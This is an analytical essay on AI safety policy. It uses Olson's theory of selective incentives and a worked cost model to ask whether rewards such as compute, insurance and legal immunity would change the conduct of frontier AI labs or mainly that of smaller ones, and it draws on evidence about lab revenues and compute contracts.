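# Why selective incentives bind smaller AI labs more than frontier leaders

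## What are selective incentives, and which could reward AI safety?

A selective incentive is a private benefit only for those who contribute to a group's shared goal, or a penalty only for those who do not. The economist Mancur Olson developed the idea in 1965 to explain how trade unions, farm lobbies and professional bodies keep their members. In AI policy, some proposals would reward developers that meet a safety standard, for example with computing power ("compute"), insurance, government contracts or protection from lawsuits. Some of these proposals aim to improve testing and security. Restraint is a more demanding aim, and means delaying, limiting or forgoing the training, use or release of a model for safety reasons.

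Such rewards may not influence all AI developers equally. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and several of them can raise or spend more than any startup can. If those companies can buy or build whatever a safety scheme offers, the rewards would influence smaller and newer developers but change the leaders' behavior little. Whether this is true depends first on how selective incentives work.

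### Olson's free-rider argument

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. When the members of a group all want a good that reaches every one of them once it exists, such as higher wages across a factory, a member who pays towards it bears the full cost of the payment but receives only a fraction of the benefit. In a large group, one payment also makes no visible difference to whether the good appears. Each member therefore does best as a free rider, someone who enjoys the good while others pay for it. Since everyone can reason this way, the group ends up with too little of the good or none, even when all its members agree it is worth having.

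In *collective action*, a dictionary entry restating the theory, Olson (2008) assumes that group members are identical. Each of ten members then gets a tenth of what its own effort produces, and each of a million gets a millionth. Let V be the value that one contribution creates for the whole group, n the number of members and c the cost of contributing. A self-interested member contributes only if V/n > c. A selective incentive worth s changes the test to V/n + s > c. In a very large group V/n is close to zero, so the incentive has to outweigh the cost almost by itself. Olson's definition includes this condition, stating that a benefit worth less to a member than the member's share of the cost will not mobilise a large group.

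A wage rise won by a union goes to every worker in the plant, but the union can reserve its insurance for members. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, founded in Britain in 1851, offered unemployment, sickness and retirement benefits, and became the country's first viable large national union. American railway workers had an even stronger reason to join a union for its insurance, because accidents were so common that many insurance companies would not cover them. Later, private insurers multiplied and governments introduced social security, and Olson judged that union insurance had probably lost much of its appeal. These changes had improved the workers' outside option, meaning the best substitute they could get without joining. Olson describes a similar change among American doctors. Local medical societies helped members fight malpractice suits, and one doctor who lost his membership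 also lost his insurance, but by the 1960s non-members could usually find cover at a higher price.

Olson wrote mainly about large groups, which complicates applying his theory to AI. When an industry has only a few firms, each notices what the others do, and they can bargain. They may or may not provide the shared good, and sometimes the largest firm gains enough to pay for it alone. Olson thought small numbers explained why business lobbies organise so readily. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. There are also fewer than 20 developers at the AI frontier, so Olson's theory implies that they might manage some cooperation without selective incentives, and that the many firms behind them should need those incentives most.

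### How far AI safety is a shared good

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that some safety work pays for itself, because customers will pay more for a product they know to be safe and a careful firm avoids lawsuits and damage to its reputation. But buyers can seldom judge how safe a complex model is, developers have trouble measuring it themselves, and many harms fall on people who aren't customers. Competition further weakens the incentive to invest in safety. A firm that cuts safety work to move faster gains on its rivals, which gives them a reason to cut too. The firms can all end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. The paper notes that this depends on at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist.

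Their model shows what a reward would do. A firm expects its rival to be careful with probability p. Let a be its payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is careless, and d when both are careless. The firm takes care if

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.

A reward worth r for taking care raises both a and b, so the left side rises by r whatever the value of p. This makes selective incentives attractive in an industry where firms have little trust in each other, because the reward is worth the same to a firm whether or not it can rely on its rival.

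Reputation is the clearest case of a good that developers share. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares them with the owners of American nuclear plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, who realised that they were "hostages of each other" because one careless operator could turn the public and the regulators against them all. The industry set up a body to inspect plants, and its mutual insurer, which the plant owners own, came to sell cover only to members of that body. This was a selective incentive in Olson's exact sense, though insurance was not the only pressure on owners, since federal regulators could revoke licences. The mechanism is plausible for AI, but no AI accident on that scale has tested the comparison, and Trout works for a company that insures AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, likewise warn that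 incidents at the industry's weak links reflect badly on the rest.

Avoiding catastrophe benefits everyone, including developers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the costs of its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefits.

Everyday reliability is much closer to a private good. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies using it to answer customers. An agency suffers when its chatbot gives bad legal advice, so agencies will pay more for a safer model. This gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even if its own reputation is unharmed. It may still invest less than would maximise the industry's total profits, because it collects only part of the gain. Tsoy does not model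 catastrophic risks, where the private motive is likely to be weakest because customers have much less reason to reward a developer for postponing a training run than for reducing a chatbot's mistakes.

Rewards also address only one source of danger, free riding. Trout imagines an idealistic founder who cares little about losses, wrongly believes that the alignment problem is solved, and releases a dangerous system hoping to benefit humanity. An insurance discount would not help in this case, because the founder is mistaken rather than free riding.

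### Which rewards are on offer

Brundage's *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* lists several possible sources of pressure, including government and company purchasing rules, checks by investors, insurers' criteria and conditions on importing advanced chips. Brundage prefers a federal law with fines but accepts that others may prefer rewards. The five rewards below are the main candidates. Each is an excludable benefit, meaning the grantor can withhold it from a firm that does not comply.

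| Reward | Who can grant it | Does it exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Governments, cloud companies, chip makers | Public compute exists for startups and universities; early access to new hardware as a safety reward is a proposal |
| Insurance | Insurers, or a mutual that developers own together | Cover exists for small and medium product accidents; a mutual for catastrophic AI risks is a proposal |
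| Public contracts | Government departments and agencies | Contracts exist; a general requirement for frontier AI audits is a proposal |
| Partnerships | Government agencies, large customers, other developers | Yes: five large developers have agreed to pre-release testing with the US government |
| Legal protection | Legislatures | A liability shield for certified developers is a proposal |

Compute has been proposed as a reward since at least Askell and colleagues, who suggested early access to the newest generation of hardware. Governments already hand out compute for other reasons. In June 2026 the British government's AI fund, Sovereign AI, announced in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million hours of processor time in three months. According to Lawfare, American programmes have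 focused mainly on universities. Small developers plainly want this benefit, but their demand doesn't show whether a company with its own data centres would change its plans to get it.

Startups such as Armilla AI and established firms such as Chubb and Munich Re sell insurance for AI products. Trout wants governments to require the major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual insurer. That would make insurance a requirement rather than a reward that a firm may decline.

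Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an independent audit before buying AI services for sensitive fields such as health and defence. They acknowledge that this rule would not affect every frontier developer, because some sell nothing to government agencies and some, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., give little priority to outside customers of any kind.

Partnerships are the only reward in the table that the largest developers have visibly taken up. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release (Claims Journal, 2026). The government offers help with security as part of the process. The agreements show that the developers found the terms acceptable, but not that any of them now builds or releases models differently.

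Legal protection is the reward with the most detailed design. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private standard-setting bodies, and that developers could choose to seek certification from one of them. A certified developer would be immune from civil suits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It would lose that immunity if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it for non-compliance. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad immunity in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Unlike the other rewards, immunity is not something a company can buy from a supplier, although a rich company can better afford to be sued.

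### The argument in its strongest form

No single author has made the whole case that such rewards bind smaller labs more than leaders. A smaller lab here means a developer of general-purpose models with far less compute, revenue and cash than the leaders. The strongest version combines Olson's reasoning with points about AI companies, and has five premises:

1. Much of the benefit of safety goes to rival firms and to the public, so developers left alone will provide too little of it.
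2. A reward changes a firm's conduct only if it beats the firm's outside option by enough to cover whatever cost of complying the firm would not otherwise accept.
3. The best-resourced developers have good outside options, such as their own data centres, their own funds to meet losses, and private customers. Smaller labs do not.
4. Restraint costs the leaders most, because a firm with a large business loses more when it trains or releases a model later.
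5. The developers best able to replace the rewards are also the ones whose restraint matters most.

It follows that selective rewards will bind smaller labs and do little to slow the frontier.

Everything here turns on the word "bind". A reward binds a firm when it changes what the firm does, and a firm can collect a reward without being bound by it. Write B for what a firm gains from complying even without a reward, C for the cost of complying, R for the value of the reward and O for the value of the best substitute. The reward binds only if

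B < C < B + (R − O).

A firm whose B already exceeds C would have complied anyway and simply receives the reward. A firm whose C lies above the whole range turns the offer down. If the substitute is as good as the reward, the range is empty and the reward binds no firm. The argument is therefore consistent with leading labs joining safety schemes, since its defenders can reply that joining required little of the labs and changed nothing. Evidence that a leader delayed or changed something to win or keep a reward would count against the argument.

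The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook because it merges two rankings of developers, one by model capability and the other by resources. Google ranks high on both. OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the most capable models but rent much of their compute from other companies. Oracle is a hyperscaler, one of the largest owners of data centres, but has no frontier model of its own. The third premise is about resources, while the worry about restraint is about capability, so the conclusion follows only for firms that lead on both. A capable lab that rents its compute depends on suppliers who could in principle attach conditions, but it might have enough cash to do without an insurer, so its outside option has to be judged separately for each reward.

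"Marginal" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean small, as in a marginal player in the market, but economists also use it for a firm close to the point where a little more reward would change its decision. In the economists' sense, rewards move marginal firms by definition, whatever their size. A small lab may be far from that tipping point because it cannot pay for an audit at any plausible level of reward, or because its customers already demand one. A very large company may be close to it if the decision is finely balanced. Whether small firms are the ones near the tipping point is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between an audit and a six-month delay.

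## Why might the same reward sway a small lab but not a large one?

An audit costs a developer roughly the same whatever its size, but the cost of a six-month delay grows with the business being delayed. A simple model that separates these two costs shows how the same reward could change a small lab's plans but not a frontier leader's.

### The compliance condition

Suppose that a scheme offers a lab some benefit for meeting a safety standard, and that the standard calls for tests, paperwork and a wait before release. A lab that cares only about money complies when

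V − A ≥ F + dR.

V is what the reward is worth to the lab over a year. A is the value of the lab's outside option, less what that substitute costs. V − A is therefore the net reward, the part that only compliance can bring. On the cost side, F is the fixed compliance cost of tests, audits and paperwork. The delay d is in years, so 30 days is about 0.082. R is the yearly income that the delay puts at risk, which may be much less than the lab's total revenue. (R stood for the reward in the formula for binding above. From here on it stands for income.)

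Askell and colleagues describe both kinds of cost in words. A careful developer spends more on data, testing and research, and takes longer, which hurts most when being first is valuable. They also mention two costs that the condition leaves out. A safety limit can make a product worse, as when a self-driving car has to travel more slowly, and a firm may decide not to build something lucrative at all, such as a facial recognition system that could undermine civil liberties. Never releasing a product is like delaying it forever, so the condition understates how much a firm loses from the strongest forms of restraint.

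The amounts cover one year and one delayed release. If a lab releases three models a year and delays each by 30 days, its d is three times as large.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Meeting the standard costs $5 million in tests and paperwork and delays a release by 30 days. None of the firms would meet it without the reward.

| Invented firm | Income at risk (R) | Net reward (V − A) | Fixed cost (F) | Cost of delay (dR) | Result of complying |
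|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small lab | $10 million | $3 million | $5 million | $0.8 million | Loses $2.8 million |
| Small lab | $100 million | $30 million | $5 million | $8.2 million | Gains about $17 million |
| Leader | $60 billion | $50 million | $5 million | $4.9 billion | Loses about $4.9 billion |
| Leader, no delay required | $60 billion | $50 million | $5 million | None | Gains $45 million |

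The small lab takes the offer, but the leader, which here has both a top model and plenty of cash, turns it down even though its net reward is larger. Without the delay, the leader would sign up and be $45 million better off. The small lab would wait up to 91 days for the reward, and the leader about six and a half hours.

The leader's outside option barely affects its refusal. Even if it had no substitute for the reward and valued the reward at $500 million, ten times the figure in the table, it would still lose about $4.4 billion by complying. The outside option matters when the standard requires only paperwork, because the leader then declines only if its substitute is worth within $5 million of the reward's full value.

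Leaders can afford substitutes for the reward. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's funds at $131 billion. OpenAI has about $130 billion, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Either company could pay for a $50 million package of security help or advice more than 2,500 times over. That wealth could explain why a leader would be indifferent to a reward for testing. The size of its business is enough to explain why it would refuse a reward for waiting.

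### Why the reward binds a middle band

Rearranging the condition gives the largest business that would still accept the offer. Subtract F from both sides and divide by d, and a lab complies only if its income at risk is no more than

R* = (V − A − F)/d.

With a net reward of $50 million, the cut-off R* is about $548 million. The hypothetical leader's income is roughly 110 times that amount. Doubling the delay halves the cut-off, and the cut-off rises without limit as the delay approaches zero.

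The reward also fails to sway the smallest labs, because the net reward usually shrinks with the firm and the fixed cost doesn't. In the example, the net reward equals 30% of the income at risk, R, up to a ceiling of $50 million. Below the ceiling, a lab complies if 0.3R ≥ F + dR, so R must be at least F/(0.3 − d), or about $23 million. The reward binds labs with between $23 million and $548 million at risk. Smaller labs would spend more on paperwork than they would gain, and larger ones would lose too much by waiting.

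A longer delay narrows this band at both ends. At 60 days it runs from about $37 million to $274 million, and beyond about 99 days it disappears. A six-month delay would cost the small lab $50 million in income for a net reward of $30 million, so it would refuse too. On these figures, the scheme could pay for testing at every lab with more than about $17 million at risk, and for short delays at mid-sized labs. It could not pay for a long delay at any lab, so it is more limited than the claim that rewards sway only small labs implies.

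The lower edge depends on how large F is in practice. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with the strictest rules then under discussion in Europe for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 arithmetic operations. The Future Society was arguing for tougher rules, although it describes its assumptions as very conservative. If the percentages apply here, a lab that spends $50 million on a model would pay at most about $700,000. The invented $5 million may therefore put the lower edge too high, at least for a standard that resembles the European rules.

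Even modest costs can fall unevenly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. One study found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms cut their data storage by 26%, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The finding the review judges robust is that small firms bore the cost, while large ones benefited from the more concentrated market that followed. Firms must comply with the privacy law, but a small firm can decline a reward. An expensive safety scheme would therefore be more likely to deter it from joining than to drive it out of business, unless customers began to insist on membership.

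Some labs may be too small to comply, however large the reward. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that small companies may lack the staff to comply, and gives this as a reason for setting legal thresholds by number of employees. A bigger reward would help such a lab only if it could hire auditors and engineers in time, perhaps by borrowing against the reward.

AI could reduce the problem. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes systems that would run evaluations, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. If automation cut the fixed cost in the example from $5 million to $1 million, the lower edge would fall from $23 million to under $5 million, bringing in many smaller labs. The upper edge would rise only from $548 million to $596 million, bringing in hardly any larger labs.

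### How much income does a delay put at risk?

A lab that postpones a new model keeps selling its old ones, so the example is far too pessimistic in assuming that a leader earns nothing during the delay.

The invented $60 billion is a realistic annual revenue for a leading lab. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. At those rates, 30 days of revenue is about $6.7 billion for Anthropic and $4.1 billion for OpenAI.

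OpenAI's autumn gives some idea of how much revenue can depend on a new model. Forlini, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article based on anonymous sources, reports that OpenAI's run rate hardly moved for two months and ended up about 20% below the company's internal expectations. The article attributed at least part of the shortfall to the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. A 20% shortfall implies a target of about $62.5 billion, so OpenAI's existing revenue held steady but was $12.5 billion a year less than expected, or about $1 billion every 30 days.

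The preceding months give a similar figure from the opposite direction. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links revenue growth of nearly 50% to demand for the company's more recent models and its business products. Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion in the quarter, or $13 billion annualized. Anthropic was weaker in the same period, which Mowshowitz attributes mainly to the quality of its models relative to rivals', but its quarterly revenue still grew by 45% to $16.8 billion. In all these cases, the quality of the newest model seems to have affected growth much more than it affected existing sales.

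This evidence is rough, because it comes from a disappointing model rather than a late one, and rivals were releasing good models in the same weeks. Still, a fifth of revenue is a more believable estimate of R than all of it. The hypothetical leader's 30-day delay would then cost about $1 billion instead of $4.9 billion, which is still about 20 times its net reward.

Counting profit instead of revenue lowers the figure further, because a firm that loses a sale also saves the cost of serving the customer. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter as 11%. If the invented leader lost a fifth of its revenue for 30 days, and 11% of that lost revenue was profit, the delay would cost it about $108 million. To cover both the delay and the paperwork, the leader would then need a net reward of $113 million, just over twice what it gets in the example.

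The 11% figure is probably too low, since most of a lab's expenses, including salaries and computing contracts, continue while a model's release is delayed. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its purchase commitments and leases by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Nearly all of it is for computing capacity and related infrastructure. The lab can put idle processors to other uses, but it still has to pay for them. The loss on a missed sale must therefore be between 11% of the price and all of it.

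The cost of a delay also depends on what customers do in the meantime. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to models from many companies, and found that use of a new model jumped at once and levelled off within a few weeks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly drew users from the company's own earlier Sonnet models. Delaying a release like that costs little, because the same customers keep paying for the older model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook the other models in usage without any matching drop in demand for them, which suggests that it brought in new business. Delaying that kind of release means going without the new business until the model comes out. The data measure how much text the models handled, not what customers paid, so they don't show how much revenue either delay would lose.

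Some losses could outlast the delay. *State of AI* (2026), a much larger study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that customers often stay with the first model that can do a particular job they need done, because they build their software and working habits around it. Each new generation of models gives developers a short period to win such customers, and models that only catch up later rarely win them. If a rival releases the first such model during the 30 days, the delayed lab may lose those customers for years. If the invented leader lost 1% of its revenue for two years, it would lose $1.2 billion, more than a fifth of its revenue for the 30 days.

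However, the same study's argument implies that the loss from a delay varies greatly. A lab that waits while no rival solves anything new may lose almost nothing. *Demand for LLMs* also found that popular applications often use several models at once, which should make it easier for a latecomer to win some of their business. Askell and colleagues point out that a follower can learn from the leader's research and knows more about the market and the regulations when it commits itself. If these advantages are large enough, R could be close to zero.

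Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that the leading labs face commercial pressure against caution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less careful competitors. Investors also watch growth. OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round, and Forlini gives slower revenue growth as one possible reason.

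The model's conclusion holds despite much of this uncertainty. For a net reward of $50 million to sway the hypothetical leader, the delay would have to put less than 1% of its revenue at risk. The evidence doesn't rule that out for a routine update, but it is hard to believe for a major release unless the lab is so far ahead that no customer would leave. The lower estimates do reduce the price of a leader's cooperation, which could be around $1 billion or even a few hundred million dollars for a month's delay. A government or a large group of customers could conceivably offer that much.

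Revenue is also a poor guide for a lab that sells almost nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which gives little priority to outside customers, has hardly any income to lose by waiting, so under the formula it should accept any reward that covers the cost of the paperwork. But a delay would also mean losing its chance of making a major advance first, and nobody has a reliable way to put a yearly figure on that.

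### If the reward grows with the firm

The middle band exists because the net reward has a ceiling and the cost of delay does not. If the net reward were instead always a fraction k of the income at risk, R, a lab would comply when kR ≥ F + dR. For a very large lab, F is negligible, so it would comply whenever k is greater than d. With a 30-day delay, the net reward would have to exceed 8.2% of the income at risk. Above that threshold, any lab past the band's lower edge would accept, including the leader, because the reward would grow with the cost of delay.

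The argument therefore depends more on the form of the reward than on how small labs behave. A public grant of processor time has an obvious upper limit, and insurance is worth less to a firm that can cover its own losses. The value of immunity from lawsuits may grow with the firm, since a developer with more users has more people who could sue it. Even so, the reward would have to be worth about $1 billion to bind the hypothetical leader for 30 days if a fifth of its revenue is at risk, and $4.9 billion if all of it is.

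### Collecting the reward without being bound by it

So far each firm has cared only about the reward and its cost. Adding B, a lab's gain from complying without any reward, turns the condition into

B + V − A ≥ F + dR.

If B alone covers F + dR, the reward is a windfall and does not bind the lab. In the example, compliance costs the small lab $13.2 million. If customers would pay an extra $15 million for an audited product, the lab would comply without any scheme, and the further $30 million it collects would not change its decision.

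Part of B is commercial. Tsoy finds that competition among the businesses that buy a model generally leads its supplier to invest more in safety, so B may be larger for a lab that sells to crowded industries. Another part is concern about how the technology affects people. Askell and colleagues assume that companies are driven only by profit because this gives a worst case, but they say they do not find the assumption plausible and warn that it can be self-fulfilling.

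For a leader, B can be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He also announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next model. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei gives better security and alignment as the reasons, and calls six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart.

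At Anthropic's October run rate, six weeks of revenue is about $9.3 billion, and a fifth of that is about $1.9 billion. The company may have lost much less, because starting training late need not delay the release by the same amount. Some of the benefit may also be political, since Amodei presents the company's measures as showing that it believes in the legislation the essay proposes. Still, a payment of $50 million could hardly have decided the matter. It is also hard to tell in advance how much a firm values restraint. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

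Adding B moves the band without widening it. Meeting the standard costs the invented leader about $4.94 billion if all its revenue is at risk. A net reward of $50 million changes its decision only if it already values compliance at between $4.89 billion and $4.94 billion. It would refuse if it valued compliance less, and would comply without the reward if it valued compliance more. A fixed reward can therefore bind a leader, but only one that was already within about 1% of complying. The same $50 million covers a far wider range of motives when the standard costs a firm $13 million.

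Research on business subsidies suggests that most recipients would have made much the same decision without them. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development*, reviewed 34 estimates of how often a local incentive changes a firm's decision about where to open, expand or stay. The typical incentive probably tips between 2% and 25% of the firms that receive it, and Bartik thinks that many of the studies overestimate the effect. If a safety reward cost its grantor $30 million per firm and changed decisions at the same rate, each changed decision would cost between $120 million and $1.5 billion.

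Choosing a factory site is very different from deciding whether to release a model, so those percentages may not apply to AI labs. It still matters whether a reward changed a lab's plans, but this can't be determined from a list of a scheme's members, because the list includes both firms that changed their plans and firms that were rewarded for keeping them. Bartik recommends comparing similar places whose incentive policies change in different ways. For AI, that would mean watching what comparable labs do when one of them gains or loses a reward. There may be enough smaller labs for such a comparison. There are only a few frontier firms, so the best available evidence is likely to be what each one did before and after an offer, along with anything its own documents show about its reasons.

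## Do the leading labs control their own compute?

The argument that rewards bind smaller labs assumes that the leaders can fall back on their own data centres. Google can, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, much of it from companies that also compete with them. Whether those suppliers could hold the two labs to a safety standard depends on what the contracts allow and how quickly the labs could find the same capacity elsewhere.

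### Who uses the chips and who owns them

The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for customers). It reports the figures in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia processor, and converts other chips by comparing peak 8-bit calculations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for instance, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion is approximate because real performance varies with the task.

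| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 | 90% range | Who owns the chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent them to OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Mostly its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Amazon and Google, which rent them to Anthropic |
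| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceXAI itself |

OpenAI's figure is well supported because the company has published the power capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts this capacity into a chip count using Nvidia's specifications and an assumed mix of models. Dividing OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill by plausible hourly prices gives a broadly similar count. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its 1.4 gigawatt figure comes from an internal memo at OpenAI, its main rival, though one Amazon campus in Indiana alone held chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company splits its chips between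 its AI lab and its other businesses.

A ranking by ownership looks very different. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly three times what DeepMind used, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Together with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, they held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. The premise that leaders have their own data centres therefore fits Google well and Meta fairly well, but it is wrong about OpenAI and Anthropic.

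Even Google does not meet all its needs with its own chips. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers. Google also pays SpaceX $920 million a month for capacity, under a contract it can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). If SpaceX withdrew, Google, unlike a lab with no chips of its own, could move chips from other uses to its AI lab, though it would lose some business.

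SpaceX, unlike Anthropic, owns more compute than its own model needs. In February 2026 it bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which owned some of the world's largest data centres. But xAI's model, Grok, did not attract enough customers to fill them. In May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the whole of Colossus 1, a site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what SpaceXAI had been using in December. By November, SpaceX was earning more than half its money from renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). A safety scheme that rewarded or penalised owners of compute would therefore affect SpaceX very differently from Anthropic.

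The December 2025 estimates of size are already badly out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, roughly four times the computing power it had a year earlier. Most of the new capacity is rented too, so both companies now depend on their suppliers for much more than they did a year ago.

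### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company published a prospectus in October 2026 for its planned share sale and amended it twice in early November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion by the second amendment, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts $276.2 billion of this as guaranteed minimum spending with the three big cloud companies. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, an investment newsletter, compared the yearly value of each commitment with the supplier's total revenue.

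| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | When can Anthropic leave? | Yearly value as a share of supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, to 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to 2033 | As with the others, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered | 2.1% |
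| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in early 2027 | 63% |

Anthropic owes the three cloud companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less with Google or Amazon than it promised, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the SpaceX figure is a maximum, and that either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their agreements early.

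These bills make restraint more expensive. Spread evenly over the contracts, the three minimums average about $34 billion a year, or $3.9 billion for every six weeks. Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks would not reduce that amount. A long slowdown would be harder to absorb, because customers have made few matching commitments. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut their spending with little or no notice. Anthropic tells investors that it must increase revenue quickly to meet its commitments.

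The SpaceX agreements make it easier for Anthropic to slow down, since it could cancel them and stop paying a few months later, but SpaceX can cancel too. A lab needs short contracts to be able to pause cheaply, but they also leave it more dependent on its suppliers' decisions.

### Does any supplier make capacity depend on safety?

There is no public sign that a contract with Google, Amazon or Microsoft makes Anthropic's capacity depend on a safety standard, but the contracts are mostly secret, so this is weak evidence that no such condition exists. Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its prospectus, including financing agreements and a chip lease, but the list in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) contains no cloud service contract. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish. SpaceX did not file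 its agreements with Anthropic and justified this to regulators by citing the 90-day exit, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

Even less is public about OpenAI, which has not filed a prospectus. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investor tracker based on suppliers' disclosures, lists $730.4 billion of OpenAI contracts. Most of the contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

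The large cloud companies publish general rules for customers, which forbid uses such as fraud, hacking and distributing child abuse material, and allow the provider to suspend an account. These rules are aimed at misuse of the service, and do not require a developer to pass safety tests before it trains or releases a frontier model.

The conditions that are public are mostly selective incentives to grow. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing, which depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that become available as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A long delay that reduced revenue or the need for chips could make the money harder to obtain, although Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the revenue targets.

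The closest thing to a safety condition on compute is a pair of posts Musk wrote in May 2026, after agreeing to the Colossus lease. He wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps" to make AI good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to take the compute back if a customer's AI engaged in "actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), a software developer, points out in the blog post *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause.

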